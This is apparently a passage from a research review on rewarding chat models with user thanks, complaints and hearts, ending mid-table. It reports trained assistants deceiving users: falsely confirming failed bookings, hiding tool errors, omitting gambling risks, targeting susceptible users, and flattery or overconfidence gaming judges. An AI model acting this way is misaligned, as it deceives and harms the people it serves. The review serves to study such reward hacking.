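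One comment for a pupil changed from "Correct. Well done!" to a paragraph that called the pupil's approach fantastic, as the simulated teacher wanted. But under the simulator's instructions, the teacher knows nothing about the homework and must never mention a calculation, so the teacher's replies could not reveal whether a comment was accurate. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, so the experiment could show the assistant adapting to its users but not changing what they wanted or believed.

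The judge in these tests was a four-billion-parameter copy of the model in training. Using a judge twice that size barely changed the average, which went from 12.5 sessions to 12.3. This makes sense if the judge mainly sorts replies into approval and disapproval, which a small model can do. A larger judge would help more if it had to assess the assistant's response itself.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections and malicious instructions from users could poison the model, and they call for better filtering. Such a filter would screen for users who are wrong or hostile. Sincere users whom the assistant has misled would be harder to detect, because their thanks look like anyone else's.

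### Old replies as training labels

User reactions can affect a judge's scores even if the judge never sees the user's reply. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody had rated these conversations, so the paper used each user's next message as a sign of how good the previous response was.

They first had a language model sort the follow-up messages to 10,000 sampled responses. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Of the neutral messages they examined more closely, 86% were new requests unrelated to the response, and the rest were related follow-up questions.

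Because so few messages were positive, Peng and colleagues broadened what counted as approval. They sorted replies into five groups: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement (building on an answer with obvious interest) and explicit satisfaction. They also relabelled some neutral replies as positive if the same user had reacted positively within two turns while discussing something similar. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They then dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled responses. By these figures, roughly three in ten of the final labels are positive.

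The relabelling step can spread a user's good mood to responses the user never commented on. Peng and colleagues checked only 20 examples and found that 90% supported the assumption behind this step. Some labels also depend on more than the user's reply, because the labelling prompt lets the language model judge the response's quality itself when the reply is unclear.

The four remaining groups become labels from y = 1 for rejection to y = 4 for explicit satisfaction. The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about a response: whether its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. With x for the input, the training loss is

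L = −Σₖ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ]

where k runs from 1 to 3, and 1(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the correct answers. This is called ordinal regression, because it uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equally large. The score is

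R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the average label under the model's probabilities. Every step counts as one point in this score, although the training doesn't assume that.

The input x consists of the conversation so far, the user's latest request and the response. It doesn't include the user's reply to that response, which supplied the label in training but doesn't exist yet when the model scores a new response. In research on dialogue systems, *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "before-utterance" prediction, which estimates a user's satisfaction before their next message arrives, from "after-utterance" prediction, which can use that message. WildReward scores a response before the user replies, and the OpenClaw-RL judge scores it afterward.

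The weight of the reply to the scored response is therefore exactly zero. What the reward model has learned is roughly

R(x) ≈ Σᵤ P(u | x) · y(u)

where u is a possible reply, P(u | x) is how often WildChat users gave such a reply to such a response, and y(u) is its label. This resembles R̄(z), the average over one user's possible replies, but it averages over people who used ChatGPT in the past. Suppose that confident verdicts tended to reassure those people, who then complained less. WildReward would give confident verdicts a higher score, even if the present user found them irritating. A policy gains nothing from the present user's reply to the response, but it can gain by writing the kind of thing that won over earlier users.

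The average also leaves out most users, because neutral replies have been removed. Suppose one style of answer draws thanks from 1 user in 100 and complaints from 2, while another draws thanks from 10 and complaints from 20. In both cases, one third of the remaining replies are positive, so the labels give no basis for scoring either style higher, even though the second annoyed ten times as many people. Users who stopped writing, whether satisfied or fed up, left no label.

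x excludes the user's reply to the scored response but includes the user's earlier messages. Someone who has been grateful throughout a conversation will probably be grateful again, and the reward model can learn to give higher scores in friendly conversations. Whether a policy can exploit this depends on how developers use the scores. Peng and colleagues had a policy write eight responses to the same prompt, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. All eight followed the same history, so a bonus for a friendly history would cancel out if it were the same for each. If a developer instead averaged the scores over a whole conversation, as Naous and colleagues did with their judge, a policy could raise its average by flattering the user early.

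The resulting policy's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The largest gains came on two tests in which a language model judges open-ended answers. WildReward itself scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer when the style is distracting. The best of the eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward did better because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Learning from user reactions evidently doesn't have to make a reward model superficial, but these results don't establish how well reactions track quality in general.

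When two datasets were the same size but one had ten times as many users, the one with more users also produced a better reward model. A wide range of users can average out one person's odd tastes, but not a tendency that most people share, such as finding a confident answer convincing.

### What 572 labels changed

Some complaints are a poor guide to quality. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, the user may well be annoyed, and the pipeline would label the refusal a bad response. Peng and colleagues had a language model check the negative labels for refusals of requests that were actually harmful. This corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

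They tested the effect with the four-billion-parameter version of WildReward. Each test question comes with a refusal and a helpful answer, and the reward model should prefer the refusal only if the request is harmful.

| Training data | Refusal is correct | Helpful answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| With the refusal check | 90.4% | 72.0% |

Without the check, the reward model did much worse than chance on harmful requests, because it had learned from annoyed users that refusals are bad. Correcting 572 labels was enough to reverse this, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 25 percentage points. Average accuracy across the two kinds of request still rose from about 63% to 81%, so the check was worthwhile. But the corrected labels seem to have partly made the reward model favor refusals in general, not just when they are right.

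The size of the effect suggests that how a reward model scores an uncommon kind of response, such as a refusal, can depend on very few user reactions. Candid bad news may also be uncommon, so complaints from a few hundred users disappointed to hear that their plans wouldn't work might have a similar influence.

Those labels would be harder to correct. A language model can recognise a harmful request and a refusal from the text alone, but it would need information about the repair business to recognise that a complaint about the bicycle forecast was unjustified. The refusal check also covers only negative labels. No similar step checks for undeserved thanks, which would favour the overconfident assistant.

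### A test for the reply weight

Since nobody sets the reply weight directly, a developer who wants to know it has to measure it. One way is to take a set of finished conversations and change only the user's closing message. The assistant's messages stay as they are. One version ends with thanks, another with a neutral line such as "OK, I'll read through this", and a third with a complaint. The judge scores all of them, and the average change is

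D = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ J(Tᵢ with thanks) − J(Tᵢ with a neutral line) ]

where N is the number of conversations, Tᵢ is one of them and J is the judge's score. In the invented formula for the bicycle example, the quality of the advice cancels out and D is exactly w. The same calculation with a complaint in place of the thanks may give a number of a very different size. In practice that number could matter more, because complaints are much more common.

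Only the closing message is easy to replace, because no later message responds to it. If a complaint replaced thanks in the middle of a conversation, the assistant's next message might still be "Glad that helped!", and the judge could mark it down for the mismatch. The wording of the complaint also matters, because "The file won't open" reports a fault that should lower a good judge's score, while "I don't like this answer" expresses little more than a reaction.

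Researchers already test reward models in much this way, except that they edit the assistant's response. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model rewrite responses so that two versions differ in one attribute and as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's bias is the average difference in reward between them:

R(A) = E[ R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A) ]

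where A is the attribute, x is the user's prompt and y is the response. The reply swap uses the same formula, with the attribute in the user's message. In one of their tests, a leading reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented details about events that never happened. A stronger language model preferred the versions with the invented details only 16% of the time.

Under their definition, an attribute counts as a bias only if the reward model favors it and a stronger judge does not. A test of the reply weight needs a similar comparison, because thanks are sometimes good evidence and a weight above zero is not necessarily a mistake. One possible standard is an expert who can check the advice, and who would therefore give the overconfident answer about the same mark whether or not the user was pleased with it.

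Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also found that a bias can depend on the topic. Their reward model strongly preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. The weight a judge gives to user replies may also vary by topic. A judge could ignore thanks when marking arithmetic, which it can check, but rely on them when marking career advice. An average over both would then understate the weight for career advice, where it matters most.

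Editing text also introduces accidental differences. If a person wrote the original thanks and a language model wrote the complaint, the judge might respond to the change in style. To deal with a similar problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have a language model add the feature they want to test, then rewrite the text to remove it, and they compare the two rewritten versions. For the reply swap, the same model would write all the closing messages, including the thanks.

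Their results also show that an average can hide disagreement on individual cases. They tested five features, including sycophancy, and asked people which version of each response they preferred. Reward models scored the sycophantic version higher about as often as people preferred it, but the two often disagreed on individual pairs. A judge's average reply weight could likewise look sensible while the judge rewarded thanks in the wrong conversations.

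Human readers should also check the edited conversations. Abolghasemi and colleagues replaced the assistant's last message, rather than the user's reply, to turn a satisfying conversation into an unsatisfying one or the reverse. GPT-4 wrote the replacements, and human annotators found that only 64% had the intended effect in one dataset and 80% in another. Writing a convincing line of thanks is surely easier, but it is still worth confirming that readers see the neutral lines as neutral.

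It would help to know how much the same judge responds when the answer itself gets worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a scoring criterion and one meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, a seven-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in the right direction in 37.7%, changed it in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and kept it the same in the remaining 44%. Stronger judges presumably do better. But if a judge often overlooks a bad answer, even a modest response to the user's thanks could strongly affect which transcripts score highest.

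For WildReward, the swap would give a weight of zero, because the reward model doesn't receive the closing message. That would be correct, but a developer would also have to replace an earlier user message, to test whether a friendly history raises the score, and edit the response, to test whether the reward model has learned to give higher scores to whatever pleased past users.

No published study appears to run the reply swap on a judge used to train conversational models. The closest measurement comes from customer service, where companies use language models to check how well human agents handle calls. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers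 then changed details that should make no difference, including the agent's name, the agent's past scores and a label describing the customer as "angry" or as a VIP. Across all the changes, 5.4% to 13.0% of the answers flipped, depending on the model.

The "angry customer" label is the part most like a reply swap, but it adds a note to the transcript and leaves the customer's own words unchanged. A flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the label made the judges harsher. The questions were also fairly narrow, such as the factual question of whether an agent said hello. A question like "How helpful was the assistant?" leaves a judge much more room to be swayed by how the user sounds. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues explicitly told the models to be fair, the models' answers became only modestly more consistent, so a developer who adds "ignore the user's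 mood" to a judge's instructions should measure the reply weight again afterwards.

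## What thanks and complaints reveal about the answer and about the user

Thanks are sometimes good evidence that an answer helped. How much they should count depends on what else could have produced them.

Suppose the would-be bicycle mechanic ends the conversation with "OK, thanks, that's all I need." Any of these could be true:

- The answer worked. The assistant showed that the business loses money at six repairs a day, and the user checked the sum and decided to keep the salaried job.
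- The user wrongly believes that it worked. The assistant called the plan excellent, and the user is about to resign.
- The user is polite. They stopped reading halfway through, but they thank everyone.
- The user's mood or trust has shifted. After several friendly messages they like the assistant, and would now thank it for almost any verdict.
- The user disliked a correct refusal. They wanted a loan application saying that they already do twelve repairs a day, the assistant wouldn't write something false, and the thanks are curt.

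A judge that reads the transcript can rule out some of these explanations. It can see a refusal, and it can recognise unearned praise if it knows enough about bicycle repair. But it can't tell from the text whether the user read to the end, or would have thanked the assistant for the opposite advice. Complaints are no easier to interpret. A user might say "That's no use to me" after a botched calculation, a refusal, or a correct calculation that they don't want to believe, or they may already have been having a bad day.

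One measure of how much thanks reveal is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of thanks after good advice divided by the chance after bad advice. Take the invented chances from before, 0.9 for a trusting user and 0.3 for a doubtful one, and suppose that good advice leaves 70% of users trusting and bad advice 20%. Thanks then follow good advice with probability 0.72 and bad advice with probability 0.42, so the ratio is about 1.7. If good and bad advice were equally likely beforehand, thanks should raise the judge's probability of good advice only from 50% to 63%. Politeness makes thanks even less informative. If half of the users who would otherwise not have said thanks did so out of habit, the chances would be 0.86 and 0.71, and the ratio would drop to 1.2.

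### Reactions as a guide to satisfaction

Users' reactions should be better evidence of whether they are satisfied than of whether they have good reason to be, though even satisfaction is only fairly loosely linked to how they react.

In one conversation that Gooding and Grefenstette reproduce, a user wants to chat about what is on television. The assistant names the wrong episode, apologises, fails to find the right one, and takes so long that the user remarks on it. The user changes the subject, and a few messages later has to go and thanks the assistant for talking. A judge that relied mainly on the ending, as BoRP's rubric does when a conversation fits several levels, would probably score this conversation too high.

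Gooding and Grefenstette compared two methods of predicting how participants' ratings ordered 5,423 pairs from 76 participants. Their language model, which reads the transcripts, ordered 70.04% of the pairs correctly. The other method, TRACE, uses the shape of the conversation instead. It represents each message as a point, placing messages with similar meanings close together, and feeds the distances between points, along with timings, into a statistical model. TRACE ordered 68.20% of the pairs correctly, which is not significantly different. The two methods disagreed on 38.7% of the pairs, and a model that combined them reached 80.17%.

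So a language model that reads the transcript once misses much of what users felt, though how much depends on the task. It scored higher than TRACE on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where Gooding and Grefenstette think users are more explicit about their satisfaction, and lower on brainstorming (67.5% against 74.4%).

TRACE doesn't look for thanks or complaints, but it still depends on user reactions because many of its measurements describe the user. These include the distance between each user message and the assistant's previous one, the distance between the user's successive messages, the time the user takes to write, and the number of turns. Shorter conversations tended to get higher ratings. A user who believes the overconfident verdict has less reason to ask follow-up questions than one who has just learned that the plan loses money. A policy could therefore earn a better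 TRACE score by leaving users too sure of themselves. Gooding and Grefenstette tested TRACE only on finished conversations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A much larger study of ChatGPT use had a classifier read the user's next message and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Gooding and Grefenstette describe the agreement between such classifiers and human satisfaction ratings in that study as marginal. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the people who checked the labels hardly agreed with one another either. Across 149 conversations, their kappa was 0.13 for the quality of the interaction and 0.46 for the topic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure for quality doesn't show that the users themselves were unsure, because outside readers often see a conversation differently from the person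 who took part.

In the same study, good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The rise could come from better answers, users' growing trust in the product, or a change in what people talked about. The ratio of good to bad exchanges was above seven for self-expression and only 2.7 for technical help.

People also differ in what it takes to satisfy them. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 assistant messages from conversations about planning recipes, gifts, trips and learning. The 90 users rated each message themselves. When language models were given the conversation up to a message, but not the user's next reply, they predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. A model that also had a summary of the same person's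 ratings in other tasks reached 0.36, and reusing one of the person's earlier scores as the prediction reached 0.33. Much of the predictable part of a rating therefore seems to come from how that person usually rates.

### When complaints help training

Unreliable reactions might still improve a model if developers collect enough of them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on two collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a site where people compare models. They first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. This is far more than in the labels behind WildReward, probably in part because Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and demands for clarification as negative feedback.

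Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS they were also the lowest in quality, and many were attempts to get around a model's safety training, where the user praised the model for going along. Such praise shows that the user got what they wanted, but a developer would not want to reward the answer that earned it.

Users' dislike of refusals explained few complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among others. Refusals can still matter in training, since correcting a few hundred labels reversed how WildReward scored refusals of harmful requests.

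For the main training experiments, Liu and colleagues took responses that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. It wrote one set from the user's request alone and another with the original response and the complaint in view. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 examples at a time. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are longer and harder. With the WildChat data, the average scores were:

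| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. The pattern was similar with the LMSYS data, except that Mistral gained nothing from the complaints on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

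They also tried a method that makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, without using what the user had said. With the WildChat data, Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, at 6.15, and its WildBench score fell slightly, to 24.3. Mistral improved on both, but much less than it did with the new answers, which also had the advantage of coming from a stronger model.

### The case that judges miss what users notice

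Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that tests like these underrate complaints, because the models that score the results often can't tell when a complaint has led to a fix. To show this, they needed answers with known errors.

They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, for 2,000 in all. Each version had one error. The first kind swapped cause and effect, the second left out a crucial detail, the third replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and the fourth reversed a logical condition. For instance, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts would lose the condition and delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint that a user might make. Then another run of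 Gemini 3 Flash, or the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the faulty answer with or without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each revision with the known solution and decided whether the error was gone.

They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real chats. Many real complaints reveal something about the user rather than a fault in the answer. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. The recipe fit the original request, and a model that learned to leave out the cheese would serve other people worse. They therefore used a language model to filter out complaints that wouldn't help anyone else with the same question, and only 47.9% of the complaints passed.

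The right-hand column of the table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, which now saw the two revisions but not the complaint, preferred the one that fixed the problem. It covers only the cases where the revision with the complaint fixed the problem and the one without it didn't.

| Data and revising model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
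| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

Complaints helped in every setting, but the judge often missed the improvement. Across all the revisions of real answers by Gemini 3 Flash, including those where the complaint made no difference, the judge preferred the version written without the complaint 55.4% of the time and the version written with it 32.5% of the time.

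The judge could usually detect the planted errors when little else differed, preferring an original o3 answer to its faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time. It had more trouble comparing two revisions that differed in many ways. When no complaint pointed to the error, the revising model focused more on tone, length and layout, and the judge seems to have rewarded that polish.

A model is also more likely to miss an error as a judge if it can't fix that error without the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had removed the error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the answer unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. If this holds generally, user complaints are most valuable for errors that the judge is likely to share with the policy. There may be many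 such errors, because developers often use similar models for both.

The controlled experiment is strong evidence that a correct complaint contains information a judge can otherwise miss. It doesn't show how often complaints are correct, because the model that wrote the complaints had also planted the errors. Nobody in the experiment complains about a good answer, as the mechanic might after being told that six repairs a day is more realistic.

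The results from real chats are weaker on this point, because Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether a revision had addressed the complaint without knowing whether the complaint was justified. If the mechanic replied "That can't be right, I'm sure I'll do twelve", an assistant that changed its estimate to twelve would have addressed the complaint and made the answer worse. The experiment would then count a judge as wrong for correctly preferring the original estimate. The filter for general relevance may have removed some mistaken complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions. But Gemini's check agreed only weakly with human annotators on real chats (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The 34% is therefore a much less certain sign of a failing judge than the 54.6%.

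The experiments also don't settle why Liu and colleagues got mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to LMSYS requests with and without the user's complaint, then had a reward model compare the two. The answer written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model didn't see the complaint and 48% when it did. That fits the argument of Don-Yehiya and colleagues well. But with the same GPT-4 judge, complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, so a general tendency to overlook corrections can't be the whole explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they revised individual answers and trained no models, so that remains to be tested.

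The controlled experiment also separates what a complaint says about the answer from the disapproval it expresses. A complaint that explained the fix raised the share of repaired answers by 9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 32 for Qwen3-8B. On a smaller set of 400 questions per model, a blunt "Wrong" or "Nope" raised that share by only about 3 and 10 points. For answers with cause and effect swapped, the blunt complaint even lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, though with only about 100 questions that drop could be chance. Roughly two thirds of the benefit came from what the complaint said about the answer, and one third from the user's disapproval alone.

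### Noise and influence

Some of what makes reactions unreliable hardly matters in training. Users have good and bad days, some people thank everyone, and some are never pleased. If none of this depends on which policy the user talked to, it adds scatter to the scores but doesn't favour any policy. For a policy π, the score of a conversation is

r = Q(π) + B(π) + e

where Q(π) is the average contribution of the advice, B(π) is the average contribution of the user's reactions, and e is chance variation that averages zero. Over n conversations, the typical size of the average of e shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. B(π) doesn't shrink.

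In the bicycle example with a reply weight of 0.3, Q is 0.560 for the candid policy and 0.518 for the overconfident one. B is 0.126 for the candid policy and 0.234 for the overconfident one, and this difference puts the overconfident policy ahead. If each policy had only ten conversations, chance variation in who said thanks would give the candid policy the higher average about 15% of the time. More data removes this noise, which makes the wrong policy win more reliably.

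A cause of thanks or complaints counts as influence if the policy can affect it, and as noise otherwise. A bad mood the user brought to the conversation is noise, while a good mood produced by flattery is part of B(π). Politeness is noise if people thank every assistant equally, but not if a chatty assistant gets more thanks than a curt one for the same advice. Complaints about correct refusals don't average out, even when the assistant hasn't affected the user's mood or trust, because they depend on how often the policy refuses. Collecting more of them only makes it clearer that refusing less would raise the reward.

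Influence can also change how well thanks indicate good advice. The likelihood ratio of 1.7 came from assuming that good advice left 70% of users trusting and bad advice 20%. Suppose training then teaches the policy a reassuring manner that leaves 80% of users trusting in both cases. The chance of thanks is now 0.78 whether the advice is good or bad, so the ratio is 1 and thanks are no longer evidence of good advice. A fixed judge still rewards them as before. A developer who had checked the judge before training would have correctly found that thanks were useful evidence at that point.

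A judge that ignores reactions avoids this but loses information, mostly about errors it would miss by itself. The planted errors show that this loss can be large. The judge can avoid much of it if it can use what a complaint says without giving weight to the disapproval. "You've left out the driving time" is a claim about the forecast that the judge can check, and its truth doesn't depend on the user's mood. "That can't be right" gives the judge much less to check, so it has to trust the user's judgement, which the assistant may already have affected.

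Thanks seldom contain anything to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left them out because they were studying how to repair answers, and Liu and colleagues used them only in the method that ignored what users said. So there is little evidence that a judge loses much by ignoring thanks. The exception is when the user also reports a result, such as that the code now runs or that the sum matches the bank's figure, because the judge can use that report.

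## What happened when models were trained on user reactions

Several groups have trained models on what users say, feel or click. None used exactly the arrangement in the bicycle example, where a fixed judge scores a whole transcript. In some experiments the user gave the score, in others a reward model trained on data from outsiders or earlier users gave it, and in one a program gave it by checking a database. How well each result applies to a fixed judge depends on what the score was based on.

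### Simulated users who score the assistant

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, in four kinds of conversation. In two, the assistant wrote a single response, either to someone struggling with a problem such as gambling or to someone whose political question revealed their opinion. In the other two, which concerned failed bookings and risky decisions, it wrote up to two responses, with a user reply in between.

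Williams and colleagues had a language model judge rate each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average over the conversation. They trained the assistant on the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated assistant. The judge's weights were fixed, but it was instructed to rate as the user would, so anything that pleased or deceived the user could raise the reward.

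In the booking setting, the user wants a ticket, a hotel room or a table, and the assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In one conversation, the user wants to surprise their parents with tickets to the musical *Hamilton* but worries that the songs might confuse them. The ticket search then fails because the database is down. Users tend to rate the assistant poorly if it mentions the error, and over training it learned not to mention it. Instead, it told users that the booking had gone through, questioned whether they should book at all, or carried on as if nothing had happened, for instance by asking for more details.

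A false confirmation satisfies the user by making them think they have a ticket. An outside judge that can see the tool's output could catch that lie. Casting doubt on the trip is harder to catch. If the user has already said that their parents might not enjoy the show, "Are you sure about this?" looks like considerate advice, and a user who no longer wants the tickets has no reason to complain.

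In the advice setting, the user hasn't decided whether to do something potentially harmful. One user, for example, wonders whether online bingo would be a safe way to unwind after work. After the assistant's first response, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation then picks the user's action at random, weighted by that estimate. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can lead them to rate the assistant more highly for the rest of the conversation, so the first response can raise later ratings by changing what the user does. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and its users became much more likely to take the harmful action.

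Of the four settings, this one comes closest to the chain from message to user state to reply to score. Training used whole conversations as good or bad examples, so the first message also got credit for the later rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is artificial, since risky decisions don't reliably turn out well. They built the simulation so that influence would be rewarded. The original model hardly ever behaved badly outside the advice setting, but random variation between its responses was enough for it to learn to influence users within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

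Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which didn't make the assistant significantly more harmful than the short ones did. This is only weak evidence against manipulation that develops over many steps, because training was unstable at that length and may have failed to find it. Filtering the training conversations with a separate judge reduced the harmful behaviour in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

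### Singling out susceptible users

Many people would not rate an assistant highly for encouraging their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users with personal problems into two groups and gave the assistant a short background note on each person. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and their notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The other users' notes suggested that they made their own decisions, and their ratings didn't reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

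The small percentage offers little protection because the assistant can tell the groups apart. If encouragement earns a higher rating from susceptible users, then encouraging only them raises the average reward whether they make up 2% of users or 50%. A smaller share just means fewer examples to learn from. An assistant that couldn't tell the groups apart would have to treat everyone alike. With a share s of susceptible users, encouragement would then pay only if

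s × gain > (1 − s) × loss

where the gain is the average rise in a susceptible user's rating and the loss is the average fall in anyone else's. At s = 0.02, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss.

The assistant learned to treat susceptible users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, and the assistant learned to encourage harm in people who liked red. In another version, the openings didn't distinguish the groups, so the assistant could identify susceptible users only from what they said later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

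The policy can therefore use user replies as evidence about the user, in addition to the judge using them as evidence about the answer. A developer can hide the replies from the judge but not from the policy, which needs them to hold a conversation.

Williams and colleagues argue that outside annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the particular person or model that will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A fixed judge should have the same advantage, but it loses some of it when it gives weight to the user's thanks. The score then depends partly on the user again, and the policy has some information about the user.

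The 2% result comes from conversations with only one response, so the assistant was finding users who were already susceptible, not making them more so. This targeting is also hard to detect, since the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

When Williams and colleagues had an assistant reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. It was often openly willing to deceive people for their supposed good. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model produces its response, so this is only weak evidence that the assistant intended to manipulate anyone.

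### Making the user's mood the reward

In the bicycle example, the user's mood affects the score only through the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, removed that step. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to comfort people, using a simulator that keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100 for the person it plays. After each response the simulator reasons about how that person would feel, updates the score and writes a reply to match. The conversation can last ten exchanges, and the reward is

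r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. This score is part of the user state z, so the user state is itself the target. No judge has to infer it from the text.

The model's average score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model in the comparison. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 dropped from 76% to 9%. However, the benchmark uses the same kind of simulator as the training, and by default runs it on the same language model, so these figures mainly show that the model learned to score well with that simulator. On everyday chat, also with simulated users, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

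Praise and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy both became much more common. In the best run, deep empathy increased more than eightfold. Advice remained rare, but in that run its effect on the emotion score changed from negative to positive, so the model seems to have learned when advice was welcome. A separate language-model judge also rated the trained models better at offering solutions. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift from shallow problem-solving to genuine empathy, which is reasonable when the user mainly wants comfort.

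This reward would work poorly for the would-be bicycle mechanic, because whether one person can do twelve repairs a day would affect the score only through how the user felt about the answer. But Wang and colleagues had instructed the model to improve the other person's mood, so it was doing what they asked. The experiment shows that training can greatly change a simulated user's mood. It doesn't test whether a model that is supposed to give sound advice would neglect that task to improve the user's mood.

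How far the mood moves depends heavily on the simulator. Wang and colleagues built a more reserved version that accepted 33.1% of the assistant's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the original. A model trained with the reserved simulator scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark, while one trained with the original scored 79.2. For models trained without a reasoning step before each response, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. Training with an easily moved simulator may therefore produce a policy that is much better at moving users, and real users may not resemble either simulator.

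### Hearts, edits and thumbs

Real users have supplied the reactions in a few cases. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used hearts, which users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. As with WildReward, a reward model was trained on past conversations and scores a response before the user reacts. It estimates the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of history, the latest request and the response.

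Han and colleagues combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts, then randomly assigned real users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Responses with "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
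| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

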